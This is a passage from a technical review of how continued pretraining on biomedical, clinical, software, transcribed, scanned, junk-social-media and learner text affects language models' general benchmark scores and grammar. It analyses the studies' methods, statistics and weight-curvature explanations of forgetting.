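CoLA is the one task of the nine that is mainly about grammar, and its fall is harder to dismiss. It does look larger than it is, because a correlation and an accuracy are on different scales. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable. If a model labels the same share acceptable, its accuracy is

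$$1 - 0.42\,(1 - \text{MCC}),$$

which gives about 82% for BERT and 74% for BioBERT. A fall of 8 points is still ten times the fall on MNLI. It is also more than four standard errors, given the 1,043 validation sentences that TensorFlow's *glue* page lists. A model that accepted every sentence would score about 70%, so BioBERT had little left of BERT's advantage over that trivial strategy.

The comparison may not have used the checkpoint BioBERT was trained from. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) started from a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. Arumae and colleagues don't specify their version of BERT, but its scores resemble Hugging Face's for the version that ignores capitals (57.29 on CoLA, 83.95 on MNLI and an identical 53.52 on WNLI). Case sensitivity probably explains little of the fall, however, since a case-sensitive BERT scored 59.6 on CoLA in Hugging Face's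 *bert-base-cased-finetuned-cola*.

Fine-tuning is a more serious complication. It may have repaired damage on MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples, that it couldn't repair on CoLA, which has only 8,551. Training-set size can't be the whole explanation, because MRPC has fewer examples than CoLA and its score rose. Arumae and colleagues also report only one score per task, so a single poor fine-tuning run could have lowered BioBERT's CoLA score.

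### RoBERTa continued on biomedical papers

Arumae and colleagues next ran a better-controlled experiment with the smaller RoBERTa. They trained it for a single pass over more than 4 billion tokens of full papers from PubMed, a biomedical collection, and compared it with its base checkpoint. They trained a second model on the same papers together with about 18 billion tokens of general text from books, Wikipedia and web pages. They trained three more on PubMed, each with a different protection against forgetting: smaller learning rates in the layers nearer the input, replay, or a penalty on changing weights that matter for general text.

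| Model | Five GLUE tasks | Questions on Wikipedia passages (SQuAD 1.1) | Names in news (CoNLL) | Average of three biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.56 | 90.20 | 90.11 | 74.69 |
| PubMed only | 83.00 | 88.73 | 87.35 | 75.74 |
| General and biomedical text together | 84.89 | 88.92 | 89.72 | 75.44 |
| PubMed, smaller rates near the input | 86.78 | 90.35 | 89.76 | 74.39 |
| PubMed with replay | 84.69 | 89.70 | 89.10 | 77.24 |
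| PubMed with weight penalty | 87.03 | 90.43 | 89.77 | 77.28 |

Without protection, RoBERTa lost 4.6 points on GLUE, averaged over only CoLA, SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Arumae and colleagues chose these five tasks because, WNLI aside, they had deteriorated most in the BioBERT comparison. They based the choice on an earlier experiment, so they weren't simply picking tasks that happened to fall in this one. But the average still overstates the loss across GLUE. Between BERT and BioBERT, the five tasks fell by 5.8 points on average, while MRPC, STS-B and QQP together barely changed. If those three also held steady for RoBERTa, its loss over all eight tasks would be about 2.9 points. Scores also fell on SQuAD and CoNLL, which played no part in the selection, so the loss was not confined to the chosen tasks.

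The model trained on mixed text is the most informative about the cause of the decline. Less than a fifth of its training text was biomedical, yet it lost 2.7 GLUE points, more than half as much as the PubMed-only model. Perplexity on general text followed a similar pattern. *CALM* (Arumae and Bhatia, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that it rose from 1.89 to 7.66 with PubMed alone and to 3.95 with the mixture. In terms of loss, the increase with the mixture was 53% of the increase with PubMed alone.

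A model that trains mostly on general text shouldn't become much worse at predicting it unless the training recipe does harm. Arumae and colleagues reused RoBERTa's original settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. A rate that high can push the weights away from where the first pretraining left them, and one more pass through the data may be too short for them to return. The recipe therefore probably caused a substantial part of the decline that a reader might attribute to biomedical text from the comparison alone.

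How large a part is uncertain, because the mixture still contained all 4 billion biomedical tokens and lacked the news articles in RoBERTa's original training text. The damage may also be smaller than the perplexities suggest, because Arumae and Bhatia's test documents came from collections that RoBERTa had already trained on. Testing a copy of RoBERTa trained only on the general text would have made the answer much clearer.

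The protected models show that biomedical gains did not require large general losses. With the weight penalty, GLUE fell by only 0.5 points and the biomedical average rose by 2.6. About half of that rise comes from a yes-or-no question task on which four of the models, including RoBERTa, scored exactly 75.41. They may all have given the same answer to every question, in which case a model could gain several points on the task just by no longer doing so.

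Arumae and Bhatia also continued pretraining the PubMed-only model on 659 million tokens of clinical notes, making five passes over them. Its score on the five GLUE tasks fell again, from 83.00 to 80.08, but it ended 3.6 points above RoBERTa at finding medical terms in clinical notes. Clinical notes are much noisier than published papers, but this second stage also restarted the learning rate on a model whose GLUE score had already dropped. The results therefore don't show how much of the 2.9-point fall came from the notes' style.

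### Biomedical abstracts with clinical notes

Losses also appeared under very different training settings. Rongali, Jagannatha and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Domain-Tuning for Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller model derived from BERT) on 2.5 billion words of biomedical abstracts and intensive-care notes. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 and only eight passages per step. They repeated the experiment with the notes alone, about 0.5 billion words.

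Their general tests were SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of them unanswerable, and SNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one description of a scene follows from another. MedNLI is a similar inference task based on clinical notes. For RoBERTa, training on abstracts and notes lowered the SQuAD 2.0 F1 score from 81.79 to 76.34 and raised MedNLI accuracy from 81.04 to 83.98. The table gives the changes for all three models.

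| Model and training text | SQuAD 2.0 | SNLI | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, abstracts and notes | −0.87 | −2.00 | +1.43 |
| BERT, notes only | −5.95 | −1.51 | +1.50 |
| RoBERTa, abstracts and notes | −5.45 | −1.79 | +2.94 |
| RoBERTa, notes only | −2.99 | −0.43 | +3.49 |
| DistilBERT, abstracts and notes | −0.78 | −2.44 | +2.20 |
| DistilBERT, notes only | −3.21 | −1.08 | +2.21 |

Rongali and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times for each task. For RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0, the standard deviation between runs was under 0.2 points, so chance variation in fine-tuning can't explain a drop of more than five points. But they ran continued pretraining only once for each version of each model, so the repeated runs don't measure how much results vary by chance at that stage. Every adapted model has its own base checkpoint, so the uncertainty about BERT's capitalization doesn't affect the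 comparison.

All three models scored about two points lower on SNLI after training on abstracts and notes, even though fine-tuning on its roughly 560,000 training examples might be expected to repair most damage. Evidently, some disadvantages from continued pretraining can persist after fine-tuning on a large amount of labelled data.

On SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa started 6.3 points ahead of BERT, mainly because it had been pretrained for longer on far more text. After continued pretraining, its lead shrank to 1.7 points, while BERT's score barely fell. The same domain text and nearly the same procedure can therefore harm one model much more than another.

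The two training collections don't show consistently whether clinical notes are more harmful than edited abstracts. BERT lost almost seven times as much on SQuAD 2.0 from the notes alone as from the notes and abstracts combined, even though the notes alone had only a fifth as much text. For RoBERTa, the notes alone did less harm than the combination, and on SNLI this was true of all three models. The abstracts are carefully written prose and may have helped BERT keep its ability to read Wikipedia, but this is a guess, since the two collections differ in size as well as content.

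Methods that limit forgetting also helped when RoBERTa was trained on biomedical abstracts and clinical notes. With a penalty on changing important weights, the model scored 81.44 on SQuAD 2.0, a general benchmark, and 83.65 on MedNLI, a clinical one. With replay, it scored 79.31 on SQuAD 2.0 and 85.43 on MedNLI. A penalty that treats all weights as equally important preserved the SQuAD 2.0 score best, at 81.84, but the MedNLI score of 80.44 was slightly below the base checkpoint's.

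SQuAD 2.0 and SNLI measure reading and inference more than grammar, so these losses don't show that the models got worse at agreement or word order. A model might lose five points on SQuAD 2.0 because it got worse at recognizing when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

### Sixteen models continued on developers' text

Peña and Herbold's average change is zero because losses in encoders offset gains in decoders. The table shows SuperGLUE scores after training on 3.3 billion tokens of developers' text. The last column gives the most probable outcome under a Bayesian test and its probability.

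| Model | Before | Change | Most probable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoders** | | | |
| BERT base | 59.3 | −4.1 | Worse, 0.451 |
| BERT large | 57.4 | +0.1 | Better, 0.435 |
| RoBERTa base | 64.8 | −4.6 | Worse, 0.999 |
| RoBERTa large | 65.2 | −2.0 | Better, 0.703 |
| ModernBERT base | 57.2 | −2.5 | Worse, 0.869 |
| ModernBERT large | 67.9 | −5.6 | Worse, 0.985 |
| CodeBERT base | 61.2 | +1.9 | Better, 0.704 |
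| **Decoders** | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 58.7 | +0.1 | Better, 0.791 |
| GPT-2 medium | 57.7 | +2.8 | Better, 0.955 |
| GPT-2 large | 60.8 | −0.7 | Worse, 0.782 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59.8 | +1.4 | Better, 0.740 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.8 | +1.2 | Worse, 0.529 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.9 | +0.3 | Better, 0.417 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 60.6 | +4.1 | Equivalent, 0.700 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 56.9 | +7.1 | Better, 0.981 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 64.8 | +1.1 | Worse, 0.492 |

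The encoders lost 2.4 points on average and the decoders gained 1.9. Most of the decoders' gain came from CodeLlama and the two StarCoder2 models. These three were trained largely on code, and Peña and Herbold think that developers' text improved them because they were weak at natural language to begin with. The other six decoders gained less than one point on average, so they roughly held steady.

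Some scores in the table also come from checkpoints saved partway through training. Peña and Herbold trained five of the smaller models on 9 to 12 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint at 3.3 billion. At that point, RoBERTa base's learning rate was still at 87% of its peak, whereas most of the larger models had completed their schedules. BERT base's loss shrank from 4.1 to 1.6 points by the end of training, and RoBERTa base recovered similarly. The encoders' average loss is 1.8 points when measured at each model's final checkpoint.

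### How the Bayesian test reaches a verdict

The test asks whether a model changed consistently across SuperGLUE's tasks, of which Peña and Herbold used seven. Let $z_i$ be the adapted model's score on task $i$ minus the base checkpoint's. The procedure, which *Time for a change* (2016) explains, gives each task a random weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. It then considers every pair of tasks, including each task paired with itself, and adds up the weight of the pairs whose average change is a meaningful fall:

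$$\theta_{\text{worse}} = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{z_i + z_j}{2} < -r\right].$$

Here $r$ is the largest change that counts as practically irrelevant. Two similar sums give the shares for "better" and "equivalent". The procedure repeats this with many sets of random weights. Peña and Herbold used the autorank software, which does 50,000 repetitions by default. The probability of "worse" is the proportion of repetitions in which the share for "worse" is the largest of the three. Peña and Herbold call a verdict decisive if its probability is at least 0.95.

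This is demanding with seven tasks. Suppose scores fall clearly on some tasks and don't change at all on the others. With the settings in *Time for a change*, which add one imaginary unchanged task at half weight, the probability of "worse" is about 0.39 if scores fall on two tasks, 0.71 for three, 0.91 for four and 0.98 for five. A decisive verdict then requires falls on at least five of the seven tasks, however large the falls are.

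This explains why the average change and the verdict seem to disagree in some rows of the table. RoBERTa large lost 2.0 points on average, yet the test leans towards "better", probably because a few large falls outweighed several small gains. CodeLlama gained 4.1 points, but its most probable verdict is "equivalent", which suggests that a few tasks improved greatly and the rest hardly moved. Only four of the 16 verdicts are decisive, two in each direction. Seven tasks are too few to detect a small or uneven effect, so the other 12 verdicts do not show that nothing changed.

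The test also treats each task's score as exact. *Time for a change* notes that this type of comparison discards the variation within each dataset, and describes a more elaborate model that includes it. This matters for SuperGLUE because COPA's 100 validation questions carry the same expected weight as BoolQ's 3,000 or more. SuperGLUE tasks also use different metrics (accuracy, F1 or exact match), and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) argues that averaging differences between incomparable metrics makes little sense.

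Even the value of $r$ is unclear. Peña and Herbold set it to a tenth of Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. That would make the irrelevant range wider when the observed difference is larger. The software's PyPI page describes it as a tenth of the standard deviation, which is a more natural choice. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, changes of up to 1 point would count as irrelevant.

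### The sudden fall of ModernBERT large

The larger ModernBERT had the biggest drop in score in the study, and the drop was abrupt. The model scored 1.1 points above the base checkpoint after 2.9 billion tokens and 5.6 points below it after 3.3 billion. Both scores come from the same training run, so the model apparently lost 6.7 points during the last eighth of its training.

The low learning rate at that stage makes rapid forgetting an unlikely explanation. Each step used 128 sequences of about 8,000 tokens, so the last stretch took 380 of roughly 3,150 steps, at 10% to 14% of the peak rate. That stretch accounts for about 2.5% of the learning rate summed over all steps. It would be strange if the first 97.5% did no harm and the last 2.5% caused the largest loss among 16 models.

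Unstable fine-tuning is a likelier cause. Peña and Herbold fine-tuned each checkpoint once per task, always with the same seed. About 20% of their fine-tuned SuperGLUE models had ill-defined confusion matrices, which typically means that a model never chose one of the possible labels. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, which include five of the seven here. This was ten times their usual rate, at which fine-tuning had failed to converge. BERT large also scored below BERT base before any adaptation, which suggests that the problem was not limited to the adapted checkpoints.

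Two failed runs could account for nearly all of the average loss. A loss of 5.6 points averaged over seven tasks totals 39 points, and a model that gives the same answer to every question might lose 20 points or more on one task. The Bayesian test's probability of 0.985 suggests that scores fell on most of the tasks, which is harder to explain by two failures alone. But the test gives little weight to the size of each fall, so two failed runs with slight falls on several other tasks could produce both the large average loss and the high probability.

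ModernBERT large may have lost some general linguistic competence, but probably much less than 5.6 points. Peña and Herbold acknowledge that they can't rule out the seed or the training settings as the cause of the drop. Fine-tuning the two saved checkpoints with several more seeds would resolve this without repeating any pretraining.

Thirteen of the 16 models in this study were scored at two checkpoints during continued pretraining, and the median difference between the two scores is 2.1 points. Llama 3.2 3B was 3.9 points below its base checkpoint after 0.4 billion tokens and 0.3 points above it after 3.3 billion. Many of the gains and losses in the table are therefore no larger than the change between checkpoints in a single run.

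### Why the findings differ

The smaller RoBERTa allows the closest comparison, because all three groups trained it. The step counts are approximate.

| Study | Domain text | Peak learning rate | Steps | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arumae and colleagues | 4 billion tokens of papers | 0.0006 | 1,000 to 4,000 | −4.6, five GLUE tasks |
| Rongali and colleagues | 2.5 billion words of abstracts and notes | 0.00005 | 600,000 | −5.5, SQuAD 2.0; −1.8, SNLI |
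| Peña and Herbold, midway | 3.3 billion tokens of developers' text | 0.00001 | 50,000 | −4.6, SuperGLUE |
| Peña and Herbold, at the end | 11.7 billion tokens | 0.00001 | 180,000 | −1.2, SuperGLUE |

Peña and Herbold's completed run did the least harm despite using the most text, and their low learning rate may be the reason. But a low peak rate doesn't always mean a small total change, because the number of steps matters too. The 2020 studies used very different batch sizes, so they took very different numbers of steps. Summed over all steps, the learning rates come to between 0.3 and 1.2 for Arumae and colleagues' run, about 1 for Peña and Herbold's and about 15 for Rongali and colleagues'. This sum tracked the growth of general-text loss in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and it was similar for the first two runs. If the learning rate explains the difference in harm between those two,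 the size of individual steps probably matters as well as the total.

BioBERT was trained much more heavily than any of these models. Lee and colleagues followed BERT's original learning-rate schedule and trained the main first version for 470,000 steps of 98,304 tokens. That is about 46 billion tokens, 14 times the amount in Peña and Herbold's main comparison. A large loss of grammatical ability in BioBERT, if real, would be compatible with small losses in models trained less heavily.

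Architecture is the best explanation for the average of zero. The 2020 studies tested only encoders. Peña and Herbold trained both encoders and decoders on the same text with the same peak learning rate, and the encoders got worse on average while the decoders held steady or improved. The comparison doesn't isolate architecture, though, because the decoders were mostly larger and three had been trained mainly on code. Some decoders also couldn't have dropped much. The GPT-2 models started at only 58 to 61 on SuperGLUE, and a BERT large trained from scratch on developers' text scored 44.9, which is perhaps close to the lowest score a model can get.

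The choice of tasks pushes the results in the same direction. Arumae and colleagues averaged tasks that had already proved vulnerable, including CoLA. SuperGLUE doesn't test acceptability, so Peña and Herbold's decoders could have lost some grammatical ability without it affecting their scores. RTE is the only task both groups used, and it is too small to settle the question.

The domain texts also differed in how familiar they were to the models. Peña and Herbold note that their main sources, GitHub and Stack Overflow, are common in the web text on which many models train, so their corpus may have reinforced what the models already knew. They also removed markup, web addresses and blocks of code, which left the corpus cleaner than ordinary developers' text. Full biomedical papers and intensive-care notes are probably further from the original training text of BERT and RoBERTa. Nobody in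 these three studies trained a decoder on such papers or notes, so the decoders' good results may be due as much to familiar text as to the way decoders learn.

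## Whether noise does harm beyond the change of domain

The biomedical, clinical and software studies changed the subject, style and cleanliness of the text all at once, so they can't isolate the effect of noise. That requires comparing clean and noisy versions of the same text, as in the last step of the three-arm comparison. Nobody appears to have done this with continued pretraining and then tested grammar. The closest experiment trained models from scratch on correct and automatic transcripts of the same recordings, and recognition errors made almost no difference to the models' grammar.

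### Correct and automatic transcripts of the same audiobooks

*GSLM2* trained two 300-million-parameter decoders on transcripts of 6,000 hours of English audiobooks, one on correct transcripts and the other on ASR transcripts. In the tests, each decoder had to choose the grammatical sentence in minimal pairs, a real word over an invented one, and a story's own ending over an ending from another story. The decoders received each test both as the original text and as a transcript that Whisper, an open-source speech recognition system, made from a spoken version. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

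| Training transcripts | Test items | Real words | Grammatical pairs | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written | 79.5 | 66.8 | 84.8 |
| ASR | Written | 81.2 | 66.9 | 85.1 |
| Correct | Spoken, then transcribed | 70.6 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| ASR | Spoken, then transcribed | 71.5 | 69.1 | 77.4 |

On written test items, the decoder trained on ASR transcripts did as well on grammar as the one trained on correct transcripts, and slightly better on the other two tests. This comparison isolates the effect of noise much better than the French broadcast study, whose transcripts and written text came from different sources.

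However, the audiobook transcripts probably contained few errors, since leading systems get only about 2% of words wrong on speech read aloud. The same project trained a decoder on Whisper transcripts of 6,000 hours of English speeches from the European Parliament, where recording conditions were worse. It scored 63.9 on the written grammatical pairs, 3 points below the decoder trained on audiobook transcripts. Extra recognition errors might explain that gap, but so might the change from novels to political speeches. The researchers could not separate the two effects because they had no correct transcripts of the speeches for comparison.

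### When recognition errors reveal the answer

In the lower half of the table, accuracy on grammatical pairs rose when the spoken test sentences were transcribed, by 4.2 points for the decoder trained on correct transcripts and by 2.2 for the other decoder. This is odd because transcription should make the sentences harder to judge, and accuracy did fall on words and stories.

The researchers traced part of this rise to the software that read the test sentences aloud. Some of the ungrammatical sentences contained words in capitals, such as "WHO", which the software pronounced letter by letter. Whisper then produced an unnatural transcript, and a decoder could reject the sentence for its strange spelling rather than its grammatical error. The decoder trained on ASR transcripts may have gained less because it assigned such oddities a higher probability, though the experiment doesn't establish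 this.

Recognition can also erase the contrast that a test depends on. If Whisper transcribes "The cats annoys Tim" as "The cats annoy Tim", both sentences in the pair become identical and the decoder can only choose at random. The researchers found that Whisper often altered ungrammatical sentences in this way on another set of pairs, which tested agreement and word endings. The decoder trained on correct transcripts chose the right agreement form in 79% of the written pairs, while the ASR-trained decoder chose it in less than 70% of the transcribed pairs. Recognition errors in a test can therefore raise or lower a grammar score, so comparing a model before and after adaptation should be done with written sentences.

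### Scanned and corrected versions of the same texts

Historical archives also hold texts in two versions: the raw output of optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages to text, and a human-corrected version. In *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) trained a separate model on each version. They used Dutch, English, French and German texts, and compared BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT with older methods that learn one vector per word.

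The noise was far heavier than in modern speech transcripts. On average, OCR got 15% of words wrong in the English documents, 19% in French, 54% in Dutch and 81% in German. The German figure is uncertain because only 17% of the documents had versions that lined up well enough to count errors.

Todorov and Colavizza measured how far the two models agreed about which words are similar. For each word $r$, they took the $k$ words with the closest vectors in each model and calculated the share that the two lists had in common:

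$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|r^k_{\text{OCR}} \cap r^k_{\text{correct}}|}{k}.$$

If "ship" has ten nearest neighbours in each model and five appear in both lists, the overlap is 0.5. Overlap fell as OCR quality fell, and on these small collections BERT and ALBERT had less overlap across versions than the simpler methods.

A low overlap shows that noise changed what the models learned, but it doesn't show that either model had a worse command of grammar. Some of the disagreement may also be unrelated to noise. The English collection had only 6.6 million characters, very little for a BERT with 108 million parameters, and two such models could disagree considerably after training on identical text from different random starting weights. Todorov and Colavizza left out continued pretraining because two untouched copies of a pretrained model agree perfectly, so their measure would give the best score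 to a model with no further training.

### Junk posts from Twitter/X

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses continued pretraining and varies the quality of text from a single source. Its junk posts are trivial or sensational rather than garbled, but the study is useful here because it has more control conditions than most work on continued pretraining.

The researchers used four models that already followed instructions: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. From a million public posts they drew junk and control sets of about 1.22 million tokens each, using two definitions of junk:

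- **Engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 such reactions.
- **Quality.** GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, separated clickbait, conspiracy theories and superficial lifestyle posts from informative or thoughtful ones. Its labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

Each model trained on its posts three times, then on 5,000 instructions with answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The base models received the same instruction training to keep the comparison fair. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and its scores below are for answers with written reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, here 4,096 tokens. The posts in this table were selected using the engagement definition.

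| Model | ARC, base | ARC, control posts | ARC, junk posts | RULER, base | RULER, control posts | RULER, junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Training on junk posts lowered every model's scores relative to training on control posts, but the drop varied greatly. Llama lost 14.9 points on ARC-Challenge, while the three Qwen models lost between 3.9 and 6.7. Most of the follow-up experiments used Llama, the most sensitive of the four, so their results probably overstate the effect on a typical model.

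The researchers report the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. Their values are above 0.3 for reasoning, long texts and safety, but $g$ is hard to interpret when the models differ this much. On ARC-Challenge, the average gap is 7.5 points, but the models' scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, mainly because one model is tiny, so $g$ is only about 0.3 before the correction. Comparing each model with itself is more informative. The average drop then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, though with only four models the 95% interval still just includes zero.

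Llama's results also depended on the share of junk in the mixture:

| Definition of junk | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Quality | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |

When junk is defined by engagement, ARC-Challenge scores fall steadily as its share rises, but when it is defined by quality, they fall only when all the data is junk. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the paper also gives a second set of scores for the engagement mixtures, including 74.9 for the one without junk. The two sets differ by up to 3 points on ARC-Challenge and 6 on RULER.

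### Why the junk posts did harm

When the researchers chose posts by length alone, Llama scored 10.0 points lower on ARC-Challenge and 16.9 lower on RULER after training on junk than after training on control posts. When they chose by popularity alone, the gaps were 16.6 and 13.7. The training text doesn't include the number of likes, so popular posts must differ in their wording or content. The researchers found that the junk posts in the engagement set were angrier and more negative than the control posts. They ruled out limited vocabulary and duplication as explanations, because the junk was about as varied in vocabulary as the control posts and contained fewer duplicates. They did not identify which property causes the harm.

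Much of the decline on ARC-Challenge came from answers without any reasoning. Of Llama's 501 wrong answers after junk training, 75% skipped the reasoning, compared with 30% of 402 wrong answers after training on posts that were merely short. When Llama chose an option without writing any reasoning, the gap between junk and control was only 4.6 points, less than a third of the gap with reasoning. The junk posts therefore seem to have changed how Llama answers at least as much as what it can work out. The researchers argue that the damage goes deeper, because in a separate set of runs the ARC-Challenge gap without written reasoning grew slightly after instruction training, from 5.2 to 7.1 points. On RULER, however, the same instruction training reduced the gap from 51 points to 19, so most of that loss was easy to reverse.

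The 2026 revision added two more controls for Llama, one trained on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and the other on randomly chosen posts, both with the same number of tokens. These controls make it possible to separate the effect of junk from the effects of further training and of tweets in general. AdvBench measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse.

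| Training text | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Junk posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages produced more than half of the 20-point fall on ARC-Challenge seen with junk posts. Random posts did no further harm, and junk posts accounted for the remaining 9.6 points. On RULER, web pages accounted for only 3.6 points of the 22.9-point fall. Switching to random posts added 13.9 points, probably because most posts are short and give a model no practice with long texts. Junk posts added the other 5.4.

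The learning rate mattered even more than the choice of posts. At ten times the usual rate, Llama's RULER score fell to 40.3 with control posts and 11.6 with junk. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6. The lower rate protected the models partly because they learned less from the posts.

### Attempts to repair the damage

The researchers first tried to repair Llama without further training by asking it to criticize and revise its own answers. Llama then wrote more reasoning but made more errors. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, though it also supplied facts and logic that Llama might not have had.

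Further training only partly repaired the models. The researchers tried up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text and up to 50,000 Alpaca instruction examples, which worked better. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the base model on ARC-Challenge and 9 points below it on RULER. The researchers conclude that the damage is deep-seated, but the repair data may have been a poor match for what Llama had lost. The Alpaca examples average only about 120 tokens, including the question, so they provide little practice in writing long chains of reasoning.

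No one seems to have independently replicated the study, and it included no grammar test. The researchers have released models and code, so running BLiMP on the junk and control versions would be an easy way to test whether grammar suffered too.

### Learner English

Essays by English learners threaten a model's grammar more directly than junk posts do, because they contain grammatical errors that the model could learn as normal usage. In *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) continued the pretraining of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on EFCAMDAT, a collection of 45 million words written by students at an online English school. Nguyen then fine-tuned the models to predict examiners' marks for essays from two English exams, the Cambridge First Certificate (FCE, marked from 0 to 20) and IELTS (0 to 9).

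Nguyen also trained separate copies on beginner (A1–A2), intermediate (B1–B2) and advanced (B2–C1) writing, with 8 million tokens each. Beginners presumably make more errors, so this comes close to varying the amount of noise within one source. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted marks (lower is better).

| Training text | BERT, FCE | RoBERTa, FCE | DistilBERT, FCE | BERT, IELTS | RoBERTa, IELTS | DistilBERT, IELTS |
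|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.08 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All levels | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Beginner | 2.18 | 2.41 | 2.13 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate | 2.06 | 2.17 | 2.12 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Advanced | 2.14 | 2.21 | 2.14 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

If grammatical errors were the main problem, training on beginner writing should do the most harm. It clearly did so only for RoBERTa on FCE. On IELTS, both RoBERTa and DistilBERT did better after training on beginner writing than on advanced writing. Domain similarity fits BERT's results better. Nguyen found that FCE essays are closest in vocabulary to intermediate writing and IELTS essays to advanced writing, and the best adapted version of BERT for each test was the one trained on the matching level.

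These differences are uncertain, because Nguyen used one random seed and tested on only about 107 IELTS essays. The levels also differ in more than errors, since beginners write shorter, simpler sentences. *BLiSS 1.0* (2025) points out that EFCAMDAT's levels record how far students had advanced in their course rather than how well they wrote a particular text. Essay marks also depend on much besides grammar, so a higher error in predicting them doesn't show that a model had become less able to recognize mistakes.

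In *Evaluating the Generalisation of an Artificial Learner*, Stearns, Ballier and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of training on real learner writing and on artificial errors. They continued BERT's pretraining separately on EFCAMDAT and on C4200M, a set of clean sentences into which a program had inserted grammatical errors. They then hid each word in 977 English texts by French students and checked how often each model's top guess was the student's word. The original BERT was right 60.0% of the time. Training on real learner writing raised this to 64.8%, while training on artificial errors lowered it to 58.6%.

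Errors alone therefore didn't help BERT predict learners' words, and the gain from EFCAMDAT probably came from its familiar topics and simple style as well as any typical mistakes. The 1.4-point drop is weak evidence that errors do harm, because Stearns and colleagues didn't train a copy of BERT on the same sentences before the program added errors. Their test also gives credit for predicting students' mistakes, so a model that had learned to rate "he go" as more likely than "he goes" might score higher.

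Minimal pairs would detect such a change directly, but Nguyen can't publish the adapted models without permission from EFCAMDAT's providers, so other researchers would have to repeat the training. A better starting point may be the Write & Improve corpus, which, according to *BLiSS 1.0*, contains learner essays and corrections of their errors. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original essays and another on the corrected ones, then test both on BLiMP. Topic and style would stay almost constant between the two training sets, and only the grammatical errors would vary.

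## How further training changes weights and representations

Continued pretraining affects a model only through its weights. The damage to general language therefore depends on how far the weights move and on how sensitive the model's loss on general text is to that movement. A standard approximation expresses this. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the base checkpoint, $\Delta$ the change in them and $L_{\text{gen}}$ the loss on general text. For small changes,

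$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \nabla L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{gen}}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The matrix $H$, known as the Hessian, contains the curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. Long pretraining on general text brings the weights near a minimum of this loss, where the slope is almost zero, so the middle term is small. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore approximate the rise in loss as

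$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance the weights have moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction.

If the weights move by 0.1 in a direction where the loss has a curvature of 100, the loss rises by ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65. If the curvature is 1, the same move raises the loss by 0.005 and perplexity by half a per cent. Moving twice as far makes each loss increase four times as large.

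Two models can therefore move equally far from the same checkpoint and forget very different amounts. Abilities that depend on directions of high curvature (where small weight changes raise the loss sharply) are the most easily lost. This may be one reason BioBERT's scores fell more on some GLUE tasks than on others. The same formula is the basis for the penalty that protected RoBERTa in the biomedical experiments by discouraging changes to important weights.

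### Testing the formula

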